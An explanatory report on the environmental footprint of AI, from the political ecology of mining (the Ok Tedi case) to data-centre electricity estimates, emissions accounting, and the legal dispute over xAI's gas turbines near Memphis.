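# AI for climate action and the political ecology of the resources AI uses

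## What political ecology is and how it applies to AI

Many plans against climate change include artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, charities and technology companies use it to forecast floods and map forests from orbit, and they hope it will help power grids waste less electricity. AI also uses electricity, water, land and metals, all of which come from particular places where people live. Political ecology is the study of how power and economic interests decide who uses nature, who gains from it and who bears the damage. A political ecologist who studies AI traces its resources back to sources such as power plants and mines, and asks whether they do any good and for whom, questions most people ask only about the finished product.

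The present debate goes back mainly to two works. Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* (2021, reviewed in Turning Point's *Mapping the Planetary Costs of AI*) traces AI systems to the raw materials, labour and data that go into them, starting from a lithium mine at Silver Peak, Nevada. *Earth for AI* (Nost and Colven, 2022) argues that "climate AI" projects can themselves be extractive. These projects use AI and the data systems behind it to monitor, predict, reduce or adapt to climate change.

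### The three questions

Political ecology began long before its researchers took an interest in computers. Roberts (2020), in *Political ecology*, dates the term to a 1972 article by the anthropologist Eric Wolf on land ownership in the Swiss Alps. The field developed in the 1970s and 1980s through studies of mines, logging and farm schemes in poor countries. Its founders disputed the popular explanation that environmental damage was caused by too many poor people using too little land.

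Soil erosion was political ecology's model case. In 1985 the geographer Piers Blaikie disputed that erosion was the fault of the people who worked the soil, according to an explainer from SESYNC, an American research centre. A farmer who ploughs a steep slope will lose soil, but she may be farming there because somebody else holds the valley floor. Blaikie therefore looked for causes well beyond the eroding field. Two years later he and Harold Brookfield turned this into a method. As Roberts summarises it, the researcher starts with the person on the land, then looks at that person's dealings with neighbours and the wider society, and only then at state policy and the world market.

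Political ecologists usually ask who controls a resource, who gains from its use, and who bears the harm. Batterbury, in *Political ecology*, notes that they often combine research with advocacy alongside the communities they study, so their case studies probably lean towards those communities. In the 1990s, as Roberts recounts, critics within the field complained that early studies treated capitalism as a single force with intentions and local people as a passive bloc. The anthropologist Michael Dove had found farmers in Borneo who willingly took up commercial rubber because the trees strengthened their claims to land. The same criticism applies to writing about AI that treats "Big Tech" and "the community" as if everyone in each group wanted the same thing.

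### An older case: the Ok Tedi mine

The Ok Tedi copper and gold mine, in the mountains of Papua New Guinea, opened in 1984 and is still operating, so the three questions can be asked about it twice, a generation apart.

Around 2000, the Australian company BHP held 52 per cent of the mine, the state 30 per cent and the mining company Inmet the rest, according to *Mining for the Future* (2002), a case study from the International Institute for Environment and Development. The state was therefore both part-owner and regulator, which mattered early on. The original plan included a dam to hold the tailings, the ground-up rock left after a mill extracts the metal, but a landslide destroyed the dam's foundations in 1984. The company proposed putting most of the tailings in the river temporarily, the government agreed, and nobody ever built the dam. By the end of the 1990s, about 80,000 tonnes of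 tailings and 120,000 tonnes of waste rock were entering the headwaters every day.

The mine brought large gains. IIED credits it with about a tenth of Papua New Guinea's GDP, a fifth of the country's exports and nearly 2,000 jobs for its citizens. Infant mortality in the area fell from around 27 per cent to under 2 per cent. Most of these figures come from BHP, and a business council supported the project behind the study, but the gains would be substantial even if the figures were heavily overstated. How the money was divided is more revealing than the total. Taxes and royalties between 1982 and 2000 came to 505.6 million kina, the national currency, of which landowners' royalties were 17.6 million, or about 3.5 per cent.

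Fish catches in the Ok Tedi river fell by 90 per cent, and the area of dead or dying forest grew from 18 square kilometres in 1992 to about 480 in 2000. The harm was uneven. Hyndman (2001), in *Academic Responsibilities and Representation of the Ok Tedi Crisis*, draws on fieldwork that began there in 1973. The Wopkaimin, who own the land around the pit, received compensation from the start and could still use much of their land. The Yonggom, downstream, lost their fishing grounds and riverside gardens. Hyndman calls the result "ecocide". Richard Jackson, who advised the company, argued that the mine had created livelihoods and that this justified the loss of some swamp forest. Hyndman replies that Jackson counted only livelihoods that come in cash. That seems right, but infant mortality did fall, and the two of them are partly describing different villages.

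Lawyers for some 30,000 people along the rivers sued BHP in Melbourne and reached a settlement in 1996. IIED values it at US$500 million, of which about US$125 million was for direct compensation. BHP also promised to adopt the most practical scheme for containing the tailings. The Carnegie Council's *An Incomplete Victory at Ok Tedi* (2000) reports that three years later the company announced that no available scheme would do much good. BHP and many foreign campaigners then favoured closing the mine early, but the government wanted to keep mining.

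According to Ok Tedi Mining, BHP left in 2002 and the mine has been wholly nationally owned since 2012. The villages with compensation agreements now own 21 per cent of the shares, according to the company's *Ok Tedi Signs Historic 4th Community Mine Continuation Agreement*. In 2025 the mine took in 9.3 billion kina and paid 1 billion in dividends and 99 million in compensation, according to unaudited figures in the company's *Ok Tedi reports strong 2025 performance results for PNG*. Compensation was about 1 per cent of revenue, but the villages also have a claim on the dividends, which they lacked in the 1980s. Control of the mine and a good part of the gain have shifted to the country and the villages, but the harm is harder to undo. In 2002 IIED expected the waste already in the river to keep killing forest for some time even if the mine shut at once.

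### Extractivism, and three things people call extraction

Latin American writers use the term extractivism for economies that run on mines like this one. Acosta, in *Extractivism and neoextractivism*, defines it as removing large quantities of natural resources, with little or no processing, mainly for export. This can include farming and fishing as well as mining. Ok Tedi fits the definition closely because it exports a concentrate that is only about a third copper. More generally, extractivism means taking resources from a place on a large scale while most of the value goes elsewhere and the damage stays. A nationally owned mine is harder to classify under this broader definition, but Acosta would probably still call it extractivist, because he finds the same pattern under left-wing governments that raised the state's share.

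In *Extractivism and Extractivismo*, Riofrancos (2020) traces the spread of the term "extractivism" from Ecuadorian protests against oil and mining to "data extractivism", "financial extractivism" and even a version for wind farms, and remarks that nearly anything can now be extracted. She sees the new uses as a sign of the concept's vitality, but also asks what its core is. That question is pressing for AI, because writers on the subject use "extraction" for three quite different acts.

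Material extraction is taking things such as ore or groundwater from the earth. It leaves less for everyone else, and the loss is measurable in tonnes, litres or hectares.

Data extraction is taking information from people and places, such as satellite images of a farm, a village's phone records, or the readings of a river gauge. Copying data doesn't use it up, so any wrong lies in whether anyone asked, who may use the result, and whether the people whose lives the data describe get anything back. Some scholars call the practice data colonialism, a claim that needs its own argument.

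Profit extraction is making money from a public problem, for instance by selling drought forecasts to a ministry. It is the hardest of the three to identify, because a company that sells a useful forecast at a fair price makes a profit but has not obviously taken anything from anyone. To show extraction, a critic needs contracts, prices and some idea of what the public would have got otherwise.

An AI project can do any one of these without the others, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. It is easy to slide between them all the same. Brodie, Fratczak and colleagues, in *Environmental Data Power*, move within a single sentence on Irish data centres from "data extractivism" to the minerals, water and energy that the buildings need. The link is real, since one building does both. But a water bill can't tell anyone whether people consented to the use of their data. (Crawford's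 list also has labour on it, such as the work of people who label images for AI systems. That is mostly an argument about pay and conditions.)

### Data centres, footprints and units

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. AI developers use data centres for training and inference. In training, the computers process many examples and adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs come close to the right answers. In inference, they run the finished model on new input, once for every forecast or chatbot reply. Developers train each version of a model once or a few times, while inference continues for as long as anybody uses it.

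The operational footprint is the energy and water used to run the computers, and the resulting emissions. The embodied footprint is the resources used and emissions caused by making the hardware and buildings and disposing of them. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) divides the life of an AI system into manufacturing, operation and end of life. The embodied footprint covers the first and last of these stages.

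A watt measures how fast a machine uses energy at a given moment, and a watt-hour is the amount of energy used at a rate of one watt for an hour. A 2-kilowatt kettle that boils for half an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours in a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. Even careful people confuse the two units. Schön and colleagues quote a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey that data centres will reach "171-219 GW in total annual electricity demand" by 2030, but gigawatts can't measure an annual total. If that much equipment ran at full power all year, it would use roughly 1,500 to 1,900 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours). Real equipment doesn't, so the true figure would be lower, but nobody can calculate how much lower from the gigawatts alone.

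### One flood warning, from the river to the mine

Google's free Flood Hub service began with forecasts for India in 2018. It is a good example because few uses of AI for climate action are easier to sympathize with.

Google's flood forecasts start with river gauges. Its early system worked only on rivers that had them. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (2021) explains that the system needed a gauge's past readings for training and its live readings for each forecast. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023) presents the successor, which also covers rivers without gauges. It learns from gauged rivers how rain turns into flow, then applies this to the others. Rainfall data then becomes the most important input, and much of it comes from public bodies. For Google's related model of flash floods in cities, the company's *How does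 the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* lists satellite rainfall estimates, data from the American weather agency NOAA, forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and Google's own weather model.

All this goes to a data centre. Google's *Helping more people stay safe with flood forecasting* describes the two models that run there. One predicts how much water the river will carry, and the other predicts which ground will flood and how deeply. Google updates the forecasts daily, so the models have to run every day.

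The computers draw on whatever power plants feed the local grid, so their emissions depend heavily on location. Turning Point quotes older figures that range from 20 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in Quebec to 737 in Iowa, so the same calculation could cause about 37 times as many emissions in Iowa as in Quebec. The chips come from factories that need extremely pure water, and those factories depend on mines for their materials. Servers and their wiring contain copper and gold, which Ok Tedi sells. Smelters mix metal from many mines, so it would be very hard to say whether any Ok Tedi copper is in the building.

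The flood model is probably responsible for very little of the environmental damage, such as dying forests, because a network that predicts river flow is tiny beside the large language models behind today's chatbots. But it does depend on an industry that builds for much larger customers. Critics and defenders disagree about whether climate AI should answer for a share of that industry's effects or only for the electricity it uses itself.

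Different organisations control different parts of the chain. Public agencies pay for most of the satellites and gauges, while Google owns the model and decides where it runs. A public body could own such a model instead, though it would still need chips and power. ECMWF, an intergovernmental body, supplies the computing for Europe's public flood-awareness system, and its researchers helped to build *AIFL* (2026), a global AI model of river flow.

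Flood Hub serves governments, aid organisations and residents at risk of flooding. It covers river basins in over 150 countries, home to 700 million people, according to Google Research. That figure includes everyone who lives where a forecast exists, whether or not they saw one in time or had somewhere to go. Warning systems are clearly needed, since fewer than half of developing countries have one that covers several kinds of hazard, according to Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*. The flash-flood model gives up to 24 hours' notice, but for now it concentrates on urban areas with more than 100 people per square kilometre, so villagers in thinly populated valleys have to watch the river themselves.

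## How AI's electricity use is measured

No electricity meter measures AI on its own. A data centre's meter records the electricity used by everything in the building, which might include training a chatbot, storing photographs and running a flood forecast. Researchers therefore have to estimate AI's share, and they use two methods, whose results differ widely. In the bottom-up method, they multiply the energy used by a single task, such as answering a question, by the number of tasks. In the top-down method, they estimate how many servers (the computers in a data centre) exist and how much electricity those servers and their buildings use.

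### Counting tasks and counting servers

A simple bottom-up estimate multiplies the electricity used per query by the number of queries. The Energy Institute, a professional body, used a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, which came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. At about a billion queries a day, that comes to 124 gigawatt-hours a year, about a seventh of what a steady load of 100 megawatts uses.

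*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) makes a generous estimate of the electricity used by AI queries. It is the latest special report on the subject from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that produces the most widely used estimates. The report assumes 10 billion queries a day at one watt-hour each, which is four times the number of prompts ChatGPT was reportedly receiving in mid-2025 and roughly three times the energy per prompt. The total is still only about 3.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, less than 1 per cent of what the world's data centres use. AI-focused data centres alone used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, judging by the agency's projections, and the queries would account for between 2 and 3 per cent of that.

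A bottom-up sum covers only the tasks that somebody has thought to count. This one leaves out training, as well as AI work that nobody types a prompt for, such as ranking search results or recommending videos. Spencer and Singh suggest that the remaining electricity goes to training, image and video generation, business use and "agents", which are AI systems that carry out a job in many steps without a person guiding each one. They also report that inference now uses more of AI's energy than training does. If that's right, a large part of the remaining electricity probably goes to inference other than short chats, but no company has published a breakdown that would show whether it does.

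A top-down estimate covers every server, whatever it is used for. The IEA's model starts from manufacturers' shipments of servers to data centres, and especially shipments of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the parallel calculations AI needs. These numbers come from the computer industry and market analysts, and outsiders can't easily verify them, though company reports offer a partial check. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, roughly a quarter of the IEA's world total for that year. But the agency's analysts had to infer Amazon's electricity use from its water figures.

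The top-down method leaves out AI that runs on phones and in cars or robots. It also can't separate AI from other computing inside a data centre, so the IEA classifies whole data centres, counting one as AI-focused if it has large numbers of servers with accelerators. This category may include work that isn't AI, and it leaves out AI that runs elsewhere.

### From megawatts to terawatt-hours

To turn the size of a data centre into a year's electricity, an analyst multiplies four numbers:

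annual energy = computing load × utilisation × PUE × 8,760 hours

The computing load is the most power the computing equipment can draw, and utilisation is the average share of that maximum it actually draws. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, for every kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses, the data centre uses another 0.2 for cooling, power conversion, lighting and other overhead.

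A hypothetical site with 100 megawatts of computing load, 80 per cent utilisation and a PUE of 1.2 would use about 0.84 TWh of electricity a year. Its computing equipment would draw 80 megawatts on average and the whole site 96, which comes to about 841,000 megawatt-hours over 8,760 hours. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) compares a 100-megawatt data centre to 100,000 households, which is about right if each household draws a little under one kilowatt on average.

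Small changes to the inputs change the estimate considerably. At 60 per cent utilisation, the same site uses 0.63 TWh. At 80 per cent utilisation and a PUE of 1.6, it uses 1.12 TWh. The estimate also depends on what the "100 megawatts" in a press release refers to. If it is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling, the figure already includes the overhead, and the site uses 0.70 TWh at 80 per cent utilisation.

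Utilisation is probably the least reliable of the inputs. Spencer and Singh define it as the share of available computing resources in use, but the formula requires the share of maximum power. The two differ because an idle server still draws electricity, so a site whose chips are busy half the time uses more than half its maximum power.

PUE is easier to measure, since it needs only two meter readings. Spencer and Singh put the best large sites at 1.1 to 1.2 and older or company-run ones at 1.5 to 1.7. Cooling accounts for most of the difference. It uses about 7 per cent of the electricity at an efficient site run by a large cloud company and over 30 per cent at an inefficient one, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025). Builders largely fix a site's PUE when they choose its location and cooling system, so old buildings with high PUEs will be around for years.

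A low PUE does not prove that a site uses little energy, because the ratio measures the building's overhead relative to its computing, not whether the computing is efficient or worth doing. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical site installs better chips that do the same work with 40 megawatts instead of 80, while cooling and other overhead stay at 16. Total demand falls from 96 megawatts to 56, but the PUE worsens from 1.2 to 1.4.

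### The IEA's figures for 2025 and 2030

Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA, slightly more than 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that this was 17 per cent more than in 2024, while global electricity demand grew by 3 per cent. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent.

The agency's central projection is that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 per cent of world electricity demand. AI-focused data centres would use some 465 TWh of that, more than three times their use in 2025. They would account for about two-thirds of the growth, and ordinary computing would account for the rest.

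These projections assume that growth will slow. For data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 to 950 TWh in five years, it must grow by about 14 per cent a year, a little below the 2025 rate. For AI-focused data centres, tripling in five years requires growth of about 25 per cent a year, half the 2025 rate. Spencer and Singh justify the assumed slowdown by citing shortages. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines take around five, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and analysts estimate that its makers can supply enough for at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027.

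The IEA's main annual publication, the *World Energy Outlook*, projected slightly higher use in November 2026. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the figure as approximately 1,000 TWh by the end of the decade, double the current level. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives the same figure and attributes it to the Stated Policies Scenario, one of the outlook's sets of assumptions about government policy. This is about 5 per cent above April's 950 TWh. The difference could reflect a real upward revision, rounding or the change of scenario. The IEA's 2025 projection for 2030 was 945 TWh, so the central estimate has changed very little in a year and a half of enormous investment.

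### Why the total rises while each task gets cheaper

The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Hardware accounts for the smaller part of this fall. According to Spencer and Singh, leading AI chips do 30 to 40 per cent more work per watt each year. They also cite research which found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Together, these two trends reduce the energy needed for a task nearly fourfold each year.

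The rest of the fall has to come from how companies choose and run their models. They use smaller models for simple questions and store intermediate results for reuse. They handle many users' requests in one batch, so that a chip fetches the model's numbers from memory once for the whole batch. They also run models with less precise numbers, which take less energy to move and multiply. Google's own engineers report that the energy used for a typical text prompt fell even more steeply, by a factor of 33 in a year.

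Electricity use still rises because people use more AI and because the tasks have changed. A high-resolution image may take ten times the energy of a short text answer, and a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much, depending on its length and resolution. "Reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and each step uses energy. Agents call a model repeatedly. Spencer and Singh's figures range from 0.05 watt-hours for a text answer from a medium-sized model to 50 watt-hours for an agent that uses reasoning. The upper figure is an estimate for a job of four to six model calls, scaled up from measurements of simpler tasks. Agents on long jobs can make far more calls.

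If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity, they did roughly fifteen times as much work. The main AI companies reported three times as many active users over about the same period, so the average user would account for around five times as much computing. The true multiple could be well below five, because the tenfold fall surely doesn't apply to everything the data centres do, but growth in the number of users alone can't explain the rise.

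Spencer and Singh also invoke the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes a resource so much cheaper to use that total use rises. This is plausible for AI computing, but it's hard to show how much of the growth in use comes from lower costs and how much from better models.

An advanced AI data centre costs 40,000 to 50,000 US dollars per kilowatt to build and equip. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running that kilowatt for a year costs 876 dollars, about 2 per cent of the outlay. An owner whose software becomes twice as efficient therefore has little reason to switch off half the accelerators, and more reason to sell twice as much computing if there are buyers. The number of accelerators shipped is therefore a better guide to total electricity use than the energy used by a single prompt.

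### What companies disclose about a prompt

Google has published the most detailed company figure. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) puts the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. The figure includes the accelerators, the servers that house them, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and the data centre's overhead. Leaving out idle machines and overhead would have understated the electricity used.

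The figure covers only inference on text prompts, so it excludes images, video and training. It is also a median, so it doesn't depend on how much electricity the heaviest prompts use. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one long agent task uses 50, the median is still 0.24, but the average is 0.74, about three times as high. To calculate total use, an outsider would need the average and the number of prompts.

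Altman's 0.34 watt-hours for ChatGPT is an average, which is more useful for this purpose, but he gave it in a blog post without explaining what it included. Researchers at Microsoft also arrived at 0.34, as a median for very large models. Theirs is a calculation rather than a reading from a company's own machines. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?* (2025), observes that the published numbers seem to converge on about 0.3 watt-hours, and also criticises the companies for not being very open. The agreement is reassuring about short text answers. It would be more so if the three figures measured the same thing. (The Energy Institute also quotes 0.02 to 0.05 watt-hours for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, but the source of that estimate is Grok itself, and a chatbot has no access to its own electricity meter.)

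The French company Mistral published a life-cycle study of one of its models in 2025. The study covers more than Google's figure because it includes training and hardware manufacturing. But Mistral reported carbon emissions, water and depleted materials instead of watt-hours, so its results cannot be compared directly with the others.

When a developer releases a model for anyone to run, outsiders can also measure its electricity use themselves. The AI Energy Score, a project of the AI company Hugging Face, tests such models under identical conditions. The IEA used its results for the text figures above, and counted only the electricity of the graphics chips. Leaving out the rest of the server and the cooling lowers the figures, but the tests also lack many of the techniques that companies use to serve millions of customers cheaply, which raises them. The scores are much better for comparing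 models than for estimating how much electricity a commercial chatbot uses.

All of these figures date from 2025, and Spencer and Singh were still relying on them in April 2026. They expect that a short text prompt uses less energy now. If so, the disclosures overstate the energy used by text prompts, and they don't help estimate how much agents use. Some governments have begun to require disclosure, but a rule that covers only simple prompts would leave out most of the energy use that matters.

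### How uncertain the projections are

Developers' plans are a poor guide to future demand. In Texas, the queue of large users waiting for a grid connection, most of them data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Data centres alone have requested 160 gigawatts. At 80 per cent load, they would use about 1,120 TWh a year, more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. These projects can't all be real, and some requests may be speculative.

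The IEA publishes four cases for data centres' future electricity use. In the 2025 version, they use about 1,200 TWh in 2035 in the central case. If AI spreads faster and suppliers overcome shortages, they use over 1,700 TWh. With better efficiency and the same demand for AI, they use about 970 TWh. If AI adoption is weaker than expected, their use levels off at around 700 TWh. The 2026 update keeps the same framework but brings the high case closer to the central one before 2030 because of supply shortages. The range widens after 2030, when new factories and power lines could ease those shortages.

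Financing is the other large unknown. The central case implies 3.9 trillion US dollars of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than the technology companies can pay from their own funds, so growth depends on whether lenders and shareholders expect a return. Technical progress could raise or lower electricity use. A more efficient model uses less energy per task, but it may also make it practical to run agents all day with nobody waiting for an answer, and past data on human users are little help in predicting how many such agents there will be. The IEA acknowledges substantial uncertainty even about how much electricity data centres use today.

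## Where the electricity comes from and who bears its costs

How much carbon dioxide data centres cause depends on which power plants increase their output to supply them. The source of the power also affects who breathes the exhaust and how much other customers pay for electricity.

### Grid power, contracts and on-site plants

Most data centres draw on the public grid. When a new one starts up, the grid operator has to raise production immediately. Wind and solar farms usually produce all they can, and nuclear plants tend to run near full output, so most of the extra electricity comes from gas or coal plants with spare capacity. Over several years, the demand also influences which plants companies build and which old ones they keep open.

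Many operators also sign power purchase agreements (PPAs), long-term contracts to buy the output of a power plant, often a wind or solar farm. The electricity rarely goes from that farm to the data centre. In a common version, the farm sells to its local grid, the data centre buys from its own, and the two companies settle the difference between the market price and a price they fixed in advance. The farm's developer gets a predictable income and can borrow against it. The contract brings new clean electricity onto the grid if nobody would have built the farm otherwise, but if other buyers were waiting, it changes little except who can claim the farm's output.

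The same question applies to nuclear contracts. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its owner, Constellation, had closed the reactor in 2019 and would restart it to fulfil the contract, adding clean power. In 2025 Meta signed a similar contract for Constellation's Clinton plant in Illinois. That plant was already running, so the deal adds no new power at first, though it may keep the plant open after a state subsidy ends in 2027.

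Gas turbines on the data centre's own site let a developer avoid the wait for a grid connection. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply roughly 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images show that about a fifth of the planned US projects have begun clearing land or building. A site with its own plant can't draw on the grid when a turbine breaks down, and an AI data centre's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. Developers therefore have to build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the site needs. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is always quicker, because orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025 and manufacturers are short of capacity.

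On-site gas turbines can also emit more carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour than gas plants on the grid. A small turbine that vents its hot exhaust emits around 550 grams, while a large modern plant, which uses the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, emits about 350.

### Two ways to count the same emissions

Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard under which they should report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways.

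The location-based method multiplies the electricity a site uses by the local grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour. The hypothetical site with 100 megawatts of computing load uses about 841,000 megawatt-hours a year. On a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it causes about 336,000 tonnes of emissions a year.

The market-based method counts the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted for. A wind or solar farm receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour it produces and may sell the certificate separately from the electricity. If the site's owner buys 841,000 certificates, it can report zero emissions from the site's electricity, although the same power plants supply the site as before. At an assumed price of 3 dollars each, the certificates would cost about 2.5 million dollars, compared with 84 million for the electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.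 Certificates sold at that price would add so little to a wind farm's income that they are unlikely to persuade anyone to build one.

The location-based figure is closer to what happens physically, but it leaves out the effect of a company's contract even when that contract got a wind farm built. It also uses the grid's average emissions, though the plants that respond to new demand may be much dirtier or cleaner than average. If a coal plant emitting 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour supplied all the extra power, the site would cause 841,000 tonnes of emissions.

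Hourly matching is an attempt to repair the market-based method. Under the usual rules a company can set solar power from a June afternoon against electricity it used on a December night. With hourly matching, the clean power must come from the same hour and from a grid that could deliver it. Suppose the site's owner contracts for a solar farm that produces 841,000 megawatt-hours a year, all of it in ten hours of each day. Annual matching gives zero emissions. But the site draws a steady 96 megawatts day and night, so the farm covers only ten hours in 24, and the other 14 hours account for about 196,000 tonnes. (The farm's midday surplus still goes to other customers and may displace some gas, which hourly matching ignores.)

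Google has bought enough renewable electricity to match its annual use every year since 2017. By its own hourly measure, about 66 per cent of its electricity was carbon-free in 2024. In a modelling study, Qingyu Xu, Jesse Jenkins and colleagues at Princeton found that annual matching did little to cut a grid's emissions over the long run, mostly because developers would have built the cheapest solar and wind farms anyway. Hourly matching cut emissions more but cost more, since buyers had to pay for batteries or for plants that run at night. A revision of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed in October 2025 would make hourly matching part of the market-based method.

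Companies can't use certificates to cancel emissions from gas burned on site. Under the Protocol, these count as a company's own direct emissions, like the exhaust from its trucks.

### Emissions from data centres as a whole

In its April 2026 report, the IEA projects that data centres' emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 per cent of power-sector emissions worldwide that year. Their emissions must therefore be around 175 million tonnes now. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so this is roughly 360 grams per kilowatt-hour.

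The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, projects a 70 per cent rise in emissions by 2030. Neither Kitson nor Kommersant's *МЭА* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the outlook, gives the base year or the emissions included, so the two projections can't safely be compared. If the outlook starts from the same 175 million tonnes, emissions would reach about 300 million in 2030, which would be consistent with 350 million in 2035. Electricity use would double by 2030, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about 15 per cent.

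The sources of data centres' electricity differ widely by region. By 2030, gas would supply around 60 per cent of it in the United States, coal nearly half in China, and renewables about 70 per cent in the European Union. Gas provides only about 40 per cent of American electricity overall, which suggests that the country's data centres rely on gas more than the average user does. Kommersant also reports the agency's finding that data centres are the largest buyers of renewable power. This is compatible with their use of gas, since a company can buy the output of a wind farm in Texas and run its servers on gas-fired electricity in Virginia.

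### xAI's gas turbines around Memphis

Carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but the other pollutants from a gas turbine mostly harm people nearby. The best-documented dispute over these pollutants is around Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI, the maker of Grok and now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, runs data centres.

xAI ran its first Memphis data centre, Colossus, partly on gas turbines that it had installed without air permits. Lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center put the number at 35 or more, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The county permitted 15 in July 2025. Chow (2025), in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, linked the data centre to surges of pollution in a historically Black part of the city. Researchers at the University of Tennessee had found from satellite data that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide close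 to the site rose by 79 per cent after xAI arrived. Tests for the city that June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but left out ozone, the main component of smog. Both findings could be right, because peaks can rise a long way and stay under a legal limit, and a few days of sampling can't represent a year.

The larger dispute concerns Colossus 2, in the Whitehaven neighbourhood of Memphis. Its turbines stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney explains in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity on xAI's schedule. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that it needed no permits, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency ruled that such turbines do need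 permits. Drone footage showed xAI's turbines still running nearly two weeks later, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group.

In March the state regulator issued a permit for 41 turbines at the site. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, appealed. It argues that the regulator never showed that the plant wouldn't worsen the air. It also objects that the permit lacks offsets, which are emission cuts at other polluters nearby, and says state rules required them because the Memphis area already fails federal smog standards.

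The number of turbines kept growing. xAI acknowledged 27 in January. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reported 59, based on messages between regulators and xAI's representatives, and found that none had a federal air permit. According to Gaffney, state regulators counted 69 that month, with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, comparable to Mississippi's largest power plants.

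Most of the pollution figures for Southaven are calculations of what the turbines could emit. In its lawsuit, the NAACP says the first 27 turbines, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts, could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and contribute to lung and heart disease. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) gives a figure of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides for the enlarged plant, along with over 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, but the larger figure is plausible, since capacity grew faster than the estimate did. Actual emissions are probably lower, because a plant with spare turbines doesn't run all of them constantly. Measuring how much pollution people breathe in would require air monitors near their homes.

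Tens of thousands of people live, work or go to school near the plant, according to the NAACP's complaint. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 94 per cent of residents within five miles on the Tennessee side are Black. On the Mississippi side, residents of nearby Colonial Hills, a mixed-income area, compare the noise to a jet engine. Gaffney met a family there whose children can't sleep. The family doubts it could afford to move. The company has built a $7 million sound wall, but it apparently does little to reduce the noise.

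The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups take polluters to court. It wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI argues that the turbines are "mobile" and so exempt, that it relied on the state regulator's advice, that the NAACP has no right to sue, and that lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional. In June the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. DiGangi (2026) reports in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security and disclosed that the military had used Grok in the Iran war.

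On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the NAACP's lawsuit over gas turbines in Mississippi, and on 30 October she rejected xAI's. She accepted that the state had told xAI it was exempt, but ruled that the state's opinion didn't bind the court and that the turbines are not mobile sources, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but she has rejected its main argument that it didn't. SpaceX had not commented publicly by 1 November. Southaven residents have sued separately over the noise, in a case the companies say rests on "flawed legal theories", and neighbours of the Memphis site sued in September.

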